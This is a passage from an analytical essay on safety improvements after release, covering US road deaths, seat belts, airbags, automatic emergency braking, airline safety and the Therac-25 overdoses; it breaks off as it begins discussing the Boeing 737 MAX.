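Evans (2004), in *The dramatic failure of US safety policy*, also argues that deaths per vehicle show no drop in response to the 1966 Act. He attributes the one sharp fall, in 1974, to the lower speeds that followed the oil embargo. But a law that applies only to new cars takes years to reach the whole fleet, so we should expect a faster decline over a decade or more rather than a sharp fall. Deaths per vehicle fell by 7% in the ten years before 1966 and by 39% in the ten years after. The oil embargo accounts for some of the later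 decline, but the rate had already fallen by 19% by 1973. This timing is consistent with an effect of the Act, but other changes in the late 1960s could also explain it.

Evans's best evidence comes from abroad. Britain's death rate per mile fell by 84% from 1966 to 2001. He calculates that if the American rate had fallen as much, about 25,000 people would have died on American roads in 2001 instead of 42,000.

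### The estimate of 200,000 extra deaths

Evans extended this comparison to Canada and Australia, which he chose with Britain for their similar language and traditions. He started in 1979, because he thinks American policy began to diverge from that of other countries at about that time. These are the falls from 1979 to 2002:

| | Deaths per year | Deaths per vehicle | Deaths per distance driven |
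|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16% | 46% | 55% |
| Britain | 46% | 67% | 71% |
| Canada | 50% | 64% | – |
| Australia | 51% | 72% | – |

Evans estimated the extra deaths by calculating how many Americans would have died each year if the American figure had fallen since 1979 by the same percentage as another country's. The United States had 0.354 deaths per thousand vehicles in 1979. A 67.1% fall, as in Britain, would have brought this to 0.116 in 2002. With 225 million vehicles, that means about 26,200 deaths, 16,600 fewer than occurred. Evans repeated the calculation for every year and added up the differences. He did this for seven combinations of country and measure, leaving out distance driven for Canada and Australia because he did not trust the long-run data. The totals ranged from 163,000 to 267,000 and averaged 214,000, which he rounds to 200,000.

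The calculation assumes that the United States could have matched the other countries' percentage declines. But the United States had the lowest death rates in the world in the 1970s, so the others may have been catching up. Kahane (2016), in *Comparison of 2013 VMT Fatality Rates in U.S. States*, a report for NHTSA, warns that the countries with the largest reductions may be the ones that were furthest behind. The National Academies' *World and U.S. Safety Trends* found some support for this: 15 other rich countries together had more than twice the American death rate per kilometer in 1975, and national rates later converged.

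But catching up can't explain why other countries overtook the United States. Evans's *Traffic Fatality Reductions* reports that Britain had 34.9 deaths per billion kilometers in 1970 and the United States had 29.6. By 2011 the British rate had fallen to 3.3 and the American rate to 6.8. The National Academies also found that every other rich country they examined improved by a larger percentage than the United States between 1997 and 2007, including several that started with similar or lower death rates. Countries' starting rates explained only about 28% of the variation in how fast they improved.

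Another objection is that Americans increased their driving more than people in the comparison countries did. In an exchange of letters (Evans and Robertson 2005), the injury epidemiologist Leon Robertson pointed out that although deaths fell 16% in the United States and 50% in Canada, deaths per vehicle fell 46% and 64%. He thought that changes in population, traffic density or the mix of vehicles could explain the rest of the gap. Adjusting for exposure narrows the percentage gap, but most of the estimated excess deaths remain. Evans later estimated that matching Britain's fall since the 1960s or 1970s would have saved about 19,400 American lives in 2011 based on total deaths, or about 16,700 based on deaths per kilometer.

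Geography explains the level of American road deaths better than it explains the trend. Kahane notes that in 2013 a mile on a rural local road in the United States was 6.6 times as deadly as a mile on an urban interstate highway, so thinly populated places tend to have high death rates. When he grouped American states with countries of similar density and climate, the states' rates were not significantly different from those of Western Europe, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But geography can't easily explain why the United States lost its lead, since it was also thinly populated in the 1970s, when it had the safest roads in the world.

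The gap between the United States and other rich countries seems real, and it persisted. Sauber-Schatz, Ederer and colleagues found in *Vital Signs* that road deaths per person fell by 31% in the United States between 2000 and 2013, and by an average of 56% in 19 other rich countries. The figure of 200,000 is less certain, because nobody knows whether the United States could have fully matched the others.

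Evans's explanation for the gap is even weaker. He blames American litigation, which he thinks made officials and the public obsess over defective cars and neglect drivers. He acknowledges that this is a personal judgment. Robertson, who had testified in injury lawsuits and said he gave away the fees, objected that Evans had no data linking litigation to death rates in different countries. Both agree that the United States was late to require people to wear seat belts. Evans attributes about half the extra deaths to this delay, which Robertson blames on politicians' arguments about personal freedom.

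These countries had access to much the same cars and knowledge, yet their death rates fell at very different speeds, so use alone evidently did not determine how quickly they fell. This difference matters more than the cause of the delay for the claim that technologies become safe after release.

### Reversals, and the people outside the car

The American death rate reached its lowest level, 1.08 per 100 million miles, in 2014. Over the next seven years it rose by 28%, and annual deaths rose by 32%. The NHTSA estimate for 2025 is still slightly above the 2014 rate, so the rate showed no net improvement over eleven years of new models and safety equipment.

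Much of the increase came suddenly. In 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans drove 11% fewer miles than in 2019, but road deaths rose 7%. Most of the cars were the same, so they can't have become much more dangerous in one year. Drivers and driving conditions must have changed, so a technology's safety record can get worse even while the technology improves.

The trend in deaths has been especially bad for pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrian deaths have risen by 31% and cyclist deaths by 27% in about a decade, according to the National Safety Council's *Deaths by Type of Incident*. Carscoops' *US Road Deaths Are Nearing A Record Low* (2026) reports that cyclist deaths reached a 40-year high in 2025, when total road deaths fell by almost 7%. People in cars and light trucks have benefited more from the recent improvement. Their deaths fell by 5.4% in 2024, compared with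 4.3% for all road deaths, according to NHTSA.

Pedestrian deaths also fell over the long run, and faster than occupant deaths, even though seat belts and airbags protect only the people inside the car. The National Academies cite a World Bank study of rich countries from about 1970 to 1999, in which American pedestrian deaths per kilometer driven fell by 76% and occupant deaths by 66%. The study found that rising incomes could explain most of the decline in pedestrian deaths.

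That decline may not mean that walking became safer. The rate divides pedestrian deaths by the distance that vehicles travel, so it falls if people walk less, even if each walk is as dangerous as before. Similarly, some of the recent increase could come from more walking and cycling. Still, a falling total can hide a growing number of deaths among people who neither bought the product nor chose its safety features.

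### Airliners

Airliner safety has improved far more than car safety. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, an essay by Aleksandar Bauranov in Issues in Science and Technology, gives approximate fatal accident rates for American aviation. There were about 100 fatal accidents per 100 million miles flown at the end of the 1920s, about 10 in the 1930s, 1 in the 1950s and 0.1 in the 1970s. These are round numbers, but they imply that the rate fell by about 11% a year between the 1930s and the 1970s. Over roughly the same period, the death rate per mile on American roads fell by less than 4% a year.

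The essay's claim that flying is now another 1,000 times safer than in the 1970s can't be right if it refers to fatal airline accidents. That would mean one fatal accident per trillion miles, or one in about 140 years at the 7 billion miles a year that the essay's own figures imply American airliners fly. But the essay also reports that American airlines had no passenger deaths in 10 of the last 15 years, so they had some in the other five. At least five fatal accidents in about 110 billion miles is a rate of at least 0.0045 per 100 million miles, which makes flying at most about 22 times safer than in the 1970s by this measure.

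Deaths can fall further than fatal accidents if the average accident kills fewer people, so the hundredfold fall in deaths that Barak reports is compatible with the smaller fall in fatal accidents. Recent rates are also very uncertain because there are so few accidents. If the true average were five accidents in 15 years, chance alone could easily produce two or eight.

The largest early improvement in aviation safety came after a mandate that the industry had requested. Aircraft makers wanted federal safety standards because people who associated flying with death would not buy tickets. Stunt pilots opposed the standards. In 1926 Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which introduced licenses for pilots and certification for aircraft, and the accident rate in the 1930s was about a tenth of the earlier figure. Part of this fall would probably have happened without the new rules, because ordinary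 passenger flights were replacing stunt shows. Stunt shows dominated aviation in the early 1920s, and in 1923 alone they had 179 accidents that killed 85 people.

Still, the makers' request fits Akerlof's account of buyers who can't judge quality, and it suggests that a credible outside standard can win those buyers back. Later crashes led to further rules and independent investigations, so the airline industry did not become safe on its own.

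The airline record also counts against Evans's theory about litigation. Evans calls the United States the world leader in air safety, and its airlines and aircraft makers face the same courts as its car makers.

### Airlines compared with private flying

Private flying, meaning flights in small aircraft for pleasure or personal travel, has become safer much more slowly than airline travel in the United States. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, has examined more than 153,000 aviation accidents since 1967, or about 2,600 a year, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Most involved small aircraft. This total isn't adjusted for the amount of flying, but it indicates how much harm continued outside the airlines while airline travel became extremely safe.

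General progress in aviation, weather forecasting or medicine can't explain most of the airlines' advantage over private pilots, because it should have helped both groups. Private pilots fly in the same country, can read the same accident reports, and go to the same hospitals if they are hurt.

The remaining explanations are that airlines must follow stricter rules on maintenance and training, employ professional crews who fly regularly and check each other's work, and fly better-equipped aircraft. Because airlines have all these advantages at once, we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributes. The comparison may also exaggerate their combined effect, because private pilots make shorter trips, with more takeoffs and landings per mile, and often use smaller airfields. A better test would follow one group of operators through a change in the rules while its aircraft and routes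 stayed the same.

Public tolerance of risk may explain why the rules differ so much. The essay cites research by the engineer Chauncey Starr and the psychologist Paul Slovic, who found that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from risks imposed on them. A private pilot takes the risk knowingly and is often the one who dies, whereas an airline passenger has no control over the flight, so an airline crash creates pressure for new rules. If this is right, the amount of hardening depends partly on who gets hurt, as well as on how dangerous the technology is and how well engineers understand it.

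### Everything changes at once

A national death rate combines the effects of many changes. *Temporal trends in motor vehicle fatalities in the United States* lists campaigns against drunk driving and speeding, safer vehicles, better roads and organized trauma care, all introduced in the second half of the twentieth century, while the population and the economy were also changing. Some of these changes can reduce deaths without preventing crashes. Research cited by NHTSA found that blood transfusions before patients reach the hospital cut deaths among those with severe bleeding by 37%. The National Academies note that congestion slows cars down and makes crashes less severe, which can also reduce deaths.

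The death rate can also fall without any car, road or driver becoming safer, if people do a larger share of their driving on safer roads. Suppose a country's drivers cover 50 billion miles a year on rural roads, with 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles, and 50 billion on urban highways, with 0.5. There are 1,900 deaths a year, or 1.9 per 100 million miles. If highway driving then triples and the death rate on each type of road stays the same, deaths rise to 2,400 a year, but the overall rate falls 37%, to 1.2. Evans makes the same point and questions whether deaths per kilometer are a good measure of public health at all.

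Differences in definition also affect comparisons between sources. The National Safety Council counted 42,789 American motor vehicle deaths in 2024, about 3,500 more than the government's road total. The council's *Comparison of NSC and NHTSA Estimates* explains that the government leaves out people who die more than 30 days after a crash and those killed in places such as driveways and parking lots.

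Government estimates allow a rough division of the credit between safer vehicles and other changes. According to NHTSA's *How Vehicle Safety Has Improved Over the Decades*, the average vehicle on the road in 2012 carried a 56% lower risk of death for its occupants than the average vehicle of the late 1950s. Over the same period, the death rate per mile fell by about 79%. If safer vehicles cut the rate to 44% of its old level, other changes must have roughly halved it again to bring it down to 21%. This calculation applies an estimate for occupants to all road deaths, and the estimate comes from the agency that wrote many of the vehicle standards. The calculation also can't fully separate vehicles from drivers, because seat belts are part of the vehicle but work only when people wear them.

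## Studies of seat belts, airbags and other car safety features

Researchers can estimate how many deaths a single safety feature prevents. They can also find out when carmakers started fitting it and when people started using it. For seat belts, those two dates were far apart.

### The seat belt from invention to use

In 1885 a New Yorker patented a belt to hold tourists in taxis, according to AAA Northeast's *A Seat Belt History Timeline*, but American carmakers only began offering belts as an option in the 1950s. In 1959 the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point belt, a single strap across the lap and chest, and Volvo let other carmakers use the design for free. A lack of knowledge or a patent fee therefore can't explain what happened next.

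Few Americans bought seat belts when they were optional. According to Waters, Macnabb and Brown's *A Half Century of Attempts to Re-Solve Vehicle Occupant Safety*, 9% of cars had them in 1963 and about 30% in 1966. Only 44% of people who had paid for belts always wore them. Wisconsin required belts in the front seats of new cars from 1961, and the federal government required them in all new cars from 1968.

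The federal rule didn't specify the three-point design, and many American makers fitted separate lap and shoulder belts with two buckles. The shoulder belts didn't adjust themselves, so a belted driver often couldn't reach the dashboard. Executives complained to newspapers that belts were ugly and expensive. They put the cost at $23 to $34, while two senators calculated that it was about $3. Ralph Nader, the best-known campaigner for car safety, accused the makers of designing belts to irritate people. Better belts were already on sale in imported European cars, though the motive Nader alleged is hard to prove. Waters and colleagues conclude that the makers, who had predicted that Americans wouldn't wear seat belts, helped make that prediction come true.

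Regulators then tried to increase belt use with more equipment. Cars from the 1971 model year buzzed when the belt was unfastened. For the 1974 model year, NHTSA required an interlock that kept the car from starting until the driver buckled up. The public hated it, and Congress repealed the requirement within a year. Around 1980, more than a decade after belts became required equipment, only 11% to 14% of people wore them.

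State laws requiring people to wear seat belts finally raised use, and they grew out of a federal dispute over airbags. In 1977 the transportation secretary ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic belts, which protect people without their having to do anything. The Reagan administration revoked the order, insurers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in 1983. The next federal rule phased in the same equipment from 1987, but it would lapse if states with two thirds of the population passed belt-use laws, so carmakers became keen supporters of such laws. New York's took effect around the end of 1984, and 29 states adopted one between 1984 and 1987.

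| Stage in the United States | Year | Years after the three-point belt |
|---|---|---|
| About 30% of cars have some kind of belt | 1966 | 7 |
| New cars must have belts | 1968 | 9 |
| First state use law takes effect | 1985 | 26 |
| About 60% of people wear belts | 1998 | 39 |
| 90% of people wear belts | 2016 | 57 |

Carmakers had to fit seat belts nine years after the belts were invented. Most people began wearing them at some point between 1985 and 1998, 17 to 30 years after the requirement. Safety seems to have improved fairly promptly if we count only the cars that had belts, but late if we count the people who wore them.

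Canada's experience shows that the second delay was avoidable. Canadians drove mostly American-made cars, and about 25% of them wore belts before Ontario passed the first provincial law requiring belt use, which took effect in January 1976. By 1998, belt use was near 90% in Canada and about 60% in the United States. Evans compared the two countries and found that use rose in much the same way once each had laws, which came about a decade later in the United States.

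American seat belt use is now 91.3%, according to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026). KSL's *Utah seat belt use reaches record high ahead of Thanksgiving travel* reports that use in Utah rose from 18% in 1986 to 93% in 2026. New Hampshire still lets adults ride unbelted. Enforcement seems to raise belt use. According to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2024* (2025), use had reached 90% in 68% of the states and territories where police can stop a driver just for being unbelted, compared with 7% of the others. Part of that gap may exist because strict laws are easier to pass where most people already wear belts.

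### How NHTSA estimates the lives a feature saves

In 2024 about 9% of front-seat occupants were unbelted in the daytime, but they made up about 40% of daytime front-seat deaths. By a simple comparison, an unbelted person would have been about seven times as likely to die as a belted one. But NHTSA figures cited by the National Safety Council show that belts lower the risk of death by 45% in the front seats of cars and 60% in light trucks, so going unbelted multiplies the risk by only about 1.8 to 2.5. The most likely reason for the difference is that people who don't buckle up also tend to drive in ways that lead to more and worse crashes.

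One way around this problem, called double-pair comparison, uses two people in the same crash. Suppose that in one set of cars neither front occupant wore a belt, and 100 drivers and 100 passengers died. In a second set only the driver wore a belt, and 55 drivers and 100 passengers died. The passengers were unbelted in both sets, so their deaths indicate how severe the crashes were. Since the same number of passengers died in each set, the drop in driver deaths means the belt cut the driver's risk of dying by 45%. For built-in features, NHTSA's analysts usually compare cars made just before and just after a model received the feature.

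In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane uses these percentages to estimate lives saved, working backward from actual deaths. If a feature cuts the risk of death by a fraction *e*, and *N* people who had it died, then *N* / (1 − *e*) would have died without it. Kahane's example starts with 381 belted drivers who died in head-on and similar crashes. Their cars had both airbags and steering columns designed to absorb a driver's impact.

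- Airbags cut the risk for belted drivers in these crashes by 25.3%, so without airbags 510 would have died.
- Belts cut it by 42%, so without belts as well the number rises to 879.
- The steering columns cut it by 12.1%, so with 1960 technology 1,000 would have died.

The three features together saved 619 lives. Adding the percentages would have given 794 by counting some people twice. Kahane applied the same reasoning to every recorded death in a car or light truck from 1975 to 2012 and extended the estimates back to 1960.

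| Feature | Lives saved in 2012 | Lives saved, 1960–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 15,485 | 329,715 |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 2,407 | 79,989 |
| Frontal airbags | 2,930 | 42,856 |
| Electronic stability control | 1,362 | 6,169 |
| All features studied | 27,621 | 613,501 |

The yearly total more than doubled, from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988. Most of the cars on the road in 1988 were already in use in 1984, and Kahane attributes the increase to the new state seat belt laws.

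Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* dates the federal rule requiring it to April 2007, with a phase-in from the 2009 model year. By 2012 every new car had it, but only about a fifth of the cars on the road did. Simple scaling suggests it would save about 6,500 lives a year if every car on the road had it. The true figure is probably lower, because newer cars are driven more than older ones.

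The totals rest on several assumptions. Kahane calls it "a leap of faith" to infer survivors whom nobody can identify. The split between features also depends partly on the order in which the calculation removes them. For instance, NHTSA's official count of lives saved directly by belts in 2012 was 12,174, which was calculated by removing only the belts and leaving the rest of the car unchanged. Kahane also assumes that people would have driven the same way without the safety features, although he accepts that a much higher death toll might have led to stricter licensing or lower speed limits.

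More recently, NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credited the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, with benefits of $17.3 trillion and costs of about $1 trillion. The agency was evaluating its own rules, but Kahane's method also counts features that carmakers adopted voluntarily. Stronger door locks, which had saved 42,135 lives by 2012, came from carmakers and an industry standard in the 1960s, before the government required them.

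### Airbags saved lives and killed children

Ford began experimenting with airbags in the late 1960s, and General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with them in the mid-1970s. In 1977 NHTSA justified its mandate by estimating that airbags would cut an unbelted person's risk of death by 40% and save 12,100 lives a year. Evans, a fierce critic of the mandate, points out that airbags inflate only in frontal crashes, which account for about half of deaths. Airbags would therefore have had to prevent about 80% of deaths in those crashes to cut deaths by 40% overall.

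Better evidence already existed from four engineers whom General Motors had asked in 1973 to review crashes that killed 706 people. They judged that airbags would have saved 18% of the front-seat occupants. That figure was probably too high, because the engineers looked only at people who had died and so missed any survivors an airbag would have killed. NHTSA dismissed the study because General Motors was an interested party. The company did have a motive to play down airbags, but its figure was much closer to later estimates of about 12% for unbelted occupants.

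Researchers had also found the danger to children. A study presented in 1972, using child dummies and baboons, concluded that an inflating airbag could injure a child. In a Swedish study from 1974, pigs stood in for children leaning on the airbag, and 8 of 24 died. An infant died when an airbag inflated in a car General Motors had sold, and NHTSA treated the case as an anomaly. In 1980 the agency still wrote that airbags would give unrestrained small children substantial protection. Carmakers had warned otherwise, but they had raised so many objections to seat belts that few people believed them.

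By July 2003 airbags had killed 144 children in crashes that would otherwise have done them little or no harm. The victims also included short women who sat close to the steering wheel. These airbags worked as designed, unlike the defective Takata airbags that were later recalled. By Evans's figures, an airbag raises the risk of death by 84% for an unbelted child in the front seat and by 31% for a belted one.

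Regulators chose airbags because they required nothing of users, but airbags became safer mainly because people learned to behave differently around them. Deaths caused by airbags fell by 90% between 1997 and 2002, and most of the improvement came from a publicity campaign that persuaded parents to put children in the back seat and short drivers to sit further from the wheel. Carmakers also introduced less dangerous airbags from the 1998 model year, but these can't have replaced most of the old ones in four years.

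Even so, airbags saved far more people than they killed. Evans himself estimates that they reduced American road deaths by almost 5% in 2003, or about 2,000 lives a year, close to NHTSA's estimate of 2,213 for 2012. The 1977 forecast was several times too high, partly because far more people now wear seat belts, which leaves fewer lives for airbags to save.

Evans also argues that the campaign for airbags led to more deaths by delaying belt-use laws, because its leaders insisted that Americans would never wear seat belts. This argument has some merit for the 1970s, when Canada and Australia were passing such laws. But in the 1980s, the threat of compulsory airbags led carmakers to support belt laws.

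The dispute delayed airbags by decades. Carmakers sold the first ones in the mid-1970s, and frontal airbags reached 95% of the cars on American roads only by 2012. The delay gave engineers some time to make airbags less dangerous, but carmakers spent much of it fighting the mandate.

### Do drivers offset safety features by taking more risk?

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the new federal safety standards had not reduced road deaths. Drivers who feel better protected may drive faster, giving up some of the added safety for shorter journeys. Pedestrians would be most exposed to the extra risk, and they get none of the protection.

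Peltzman fitted a statistical model to American traffic death rates from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, speed, alcohol consumption and the share of young drivers. He then used it to forecast deaths from 1966 to 1972 as if there had been no federal standards. Engineering studies suggested that deaths would be 20% higher without the required equipment, so actual deaths should have been well below the forecast. Instead, total deaths were close to it. Fewer car occupants died than forecast, but more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal crashes. Peltzman concluded that drivers' behavior had offset the gain almost completely.

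Double-pair comparison can't test this argument, because it measures only the chance of dying in a given crash, not the number of crashes. But Kahane's later estimates suggest a simpler explanation for Peltzman's result. In 1972 many cars on the road predated the standards and few people wore belts, so safety features prevented only about 5% of potential occupant deaths that year. A forecast built on 19 years of data could easily be too imprecise to detect an effect of that size. The engineering studies had overestimated how many deaths the standards would prevent by then, and Peltzman may have wrongly attributed the shortfall to a change in driving.

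The epidemiologist Leon Robertson objected in 1977 that Peltzman's totals included vehicles, such as motorcycles, that the car standards did not cover. John Graham and Steven Garber showed in 1984 that Peltzman's result depended on the mathematical form of his model, and that a different form implied that the standards had saved many lives.

State belt laws later provided a better test because they took effect at different times. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared states before and after the laws. They found that higher belt use reduced total deaths, and found no significant rise in deaths among people outside the car. But the reduction was smaller than NHTSA's figures implied, possibly because the laws first persuaded cautious drivers, who were less likely to crash anyway. The long fall in American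 pedestrian deaths per mile also fits poorly with the idea that riskier driving cancelled out all the benefits of safety features, although people may have walked less.

Drivers sometimes offset part of a safety feature's benefit by driving less carefully, especially when they can feel the feature working. In a trial with Munich taxis in the 1980s, cars with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as cars without them, and observers saw the drivers with antilock brakes driving less carefully. Drivers can test their brakes on any wet road, but they notice an energy-absorbing steering column only in a crash, so they have little reason to drive differently because of it.

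### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't. Carmakers fitted it to nearly all new American cars years before any law required them to. In 2016 twenty of them pledged to put it on at least 95% of their light vehicles. All twenty had done so by August 2023, according to *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Several companies left much of the work until the last year. In that year General Motors went from 73% to 98% and Porsche from 70% to 96%.

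The pledge was voluntary, but NHTSA and IIHS had brokered it, and Consumer Reports helped check that companies kept it. Its standard was also low, since a system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 miles per hour in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) worked well and improved after release. Carmakers and NHTSA pooled records on 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes for a study described in MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025). AEB cut rear-end crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. Because the study counts all crashes, not just injuries in crashes, these figures already include the effect of any drop in drivers' attention. Systems designed to detect pedestrians had a much smaller benefit, cutting frontal crashes with pedestrians,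 cyclists and similar road users by 9%.

In 2024 NHTSA issued a much stricter rule, which requires automatic emergency braking systems to work at speeds of up to 90 miles per hour and avoid hitting vehicles and pedestrians in a series of tests. The rule gave large carmakers until September 2029 to comply. On November 24, 2026 the agency proposed extending the deadline to September 2031, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is formally published, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final change.

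NHTSA says automatic emergency braking has progressed less than expected, and that 2025 models still struggle at high speed and in poor light. The weak performance in the dark matters most to pedestrians. NHTSA has also asked for evidence on the dangers of unexpected braking, and the airbag deaths are a good reason to take such side effects seriously. But Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary and finds it odd that the government is speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

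American car safety rules are often late. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026), which summarizes a Congressional Research Service report, says that Congress ordered 22 rules from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) between 2012 and 2015. By 2022 the agency had finished six, all after their legal deadlines. The time regulators take to write a rule therefore adds to the time carmakers take to redesign cars and drivers take to replace their old ones.

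### Standards in other countries

Safety rules for new cars still differ widely between countries. The European Union has required automatic emergency braking in all new cars since July 2024, though its tests are less demanding than the planned American ones. Since the mid-2000s, it has also tested how badly the front of a car would injure a pedestrian. NHTSA first proposed a comparable standard in 2024. Evans wrote in 2004 that American airbags had to inflate faster than those elsewhere because American tests used unbelted dummies, while other countries used belted ones. He thinks this made American airbags more likely to injure people.

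The gap is much wider between rich and poor countries. The World Health Organization's *Global Status Report on Road Safety 2023* found that only 35 countries had laws covering all the main vehicle safety features. In 2016 Global NCAP, IIHS and a Latin American partner crashed the cheapest Nissan sedan sold in Mexico, the Tsuru, into the cheapest one sold in the United States. The crash would probably have killed the driver of the Tsuru, which had no airbags, and left the driver of the American model with only minor injuries. Nissan had known how to build the safer car for decades, and sold it where the law and customers demanded it.

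## Accident investigations of software in aircraft and radiation machines

Accident investigators can often use wreckage, recorded data and company documents to find out why people left a hazard in place. Statistics on the lives saved by seat belts and airbags provide little evidence about this. The investigators' findings also provide evidence for testing the prediction that success makes people careless.

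But investigators can't tell from one accident how common a failure is. If staff at 1,000 hospitals ignore the same warning message and a patient dies at one of them, the investigators will learn that staff there ignored the message, but they have no reason to visit the other 999. Investigators also know how events turned out, which can make a warning look clearer than it was at the time.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

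The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, began selling in late 1982. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner give the fullest account in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). They pieced the events together from lawsuits and regulators' files and had to infer much about how AECL developed its software.

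The machine treated shallow tumors with an electron beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumors, it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out and absorbed much of their energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive around 100 times the intended dose.

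AECL had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with a French company. Both were older machines with a computer added for convenience, and they kept their hardware interlocks, circuits or mechanical devices that block the beam when something is out of place. For the Therac-25, AECL left out some of this hardware and relied on software for many of the checks. A single programmer developed the software from the Therac-6 program, and AECL also reused routines from the Therac-20.

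In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no justification for the figure. The company's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when questioned, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use.

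AECL installed eleven machines, and some ran for two years without a known accident. The one in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients before its first serious accident. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a risk as high as 0.6% per patient. A normal single dose is about 200 rads, and these were the overdoses:

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Harm to the patient | AECL's first response |
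|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Said the fault that the hospital suspected was impossible |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November | Suspected a faulty switch |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Chronic skin ulcer and minor disability | Said the machine could not have caused the injury |
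| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died after five months | Said an overdose was impossible |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 | Died after three weeks | Reproduced the fault after the hospital explained how |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April | Found a different software fault |

AECL's denials made later accidents harder to recognize. Its engineers couldn't reproduce the Hamilton failure, but modified the switches that sensed the turntable's position and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude" (100,000 times). Staff at Yakima believed this and looked for other causes of their patient's burns, even x-raying her heating pad to compare its wires with the marks on her skin. According to Tyler's physicist, AECL said after the March accident that it knew of no overexposures. By then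 it knew about Hamilton, and the Marietta patient had sued AECL four months earlier.

In the Tyler accidents, the operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake instead of "e" for electron, then went back and corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a programming error kept it from registering most changes made during that time. An experienced operator could finish the correction before the eight seconds were up. The screen then showed the right treatment, but the machine combined the strong beam for X-rays with the turntable position for electrons.

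In March the patient felt something like an electric shock and tried to get up. The operator could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Her screen displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also showed a dose far below the prescription, because the beam had overwhelmed the sensors. She pressed a key to continue, and the beam struck him again. Operators routinely continued treatment this way after a fault. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. The Tyler operator had learned in training that an overdose was virtually impossible. Vaughan called such conditions the normalization of deviance.

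After the April accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, practiced the sequence with the operator until he could type it fast enough to produce the fault at will. AECL then sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the up-arrow key and tape over its contacts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger.

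Disabling the key did not fix the fault that caused the next accident. Elsewhere in the program, a counter could hold numbers only up to 255, after which it returned to zero. At zero, the program skipped its check of the turntable, and in January 1987 an operator at Yakima pressed a button just as the counter reached zero. AECL's quality assurance manager said that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented this accident, but nobody had installed them yet.

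People outside AECL proposed better protection long before the company adopted it. In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to check the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November. The regulator also wanted the machine to require a full reset after a dose fault, but AECL only cut the number of permitted restarts from five to three. In February 1987, 20 months after the first overdose, American and Canadian regulators had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. AECL's final plan, in July, included the turntable device and a circuit that shut off the beam after one unsafe pulse, whatever the software did. An FDA official wrote that some software errors might remain, but that he was confident the new features would prevent catastrophic results.

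The Therac-25 became safer after its release, but Leveson and Turner credit the users with finding the problems and forcing AECL to respond. Regulators insisted on hardware protection.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which entered service in May 2017, was the 12th variant of an airliner that the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 1967. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157. The most detailed official history of the aircraft's development is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

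Boeing had fitted the MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward and higher. The engines tended to lift the nose in some steep maneuvers, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

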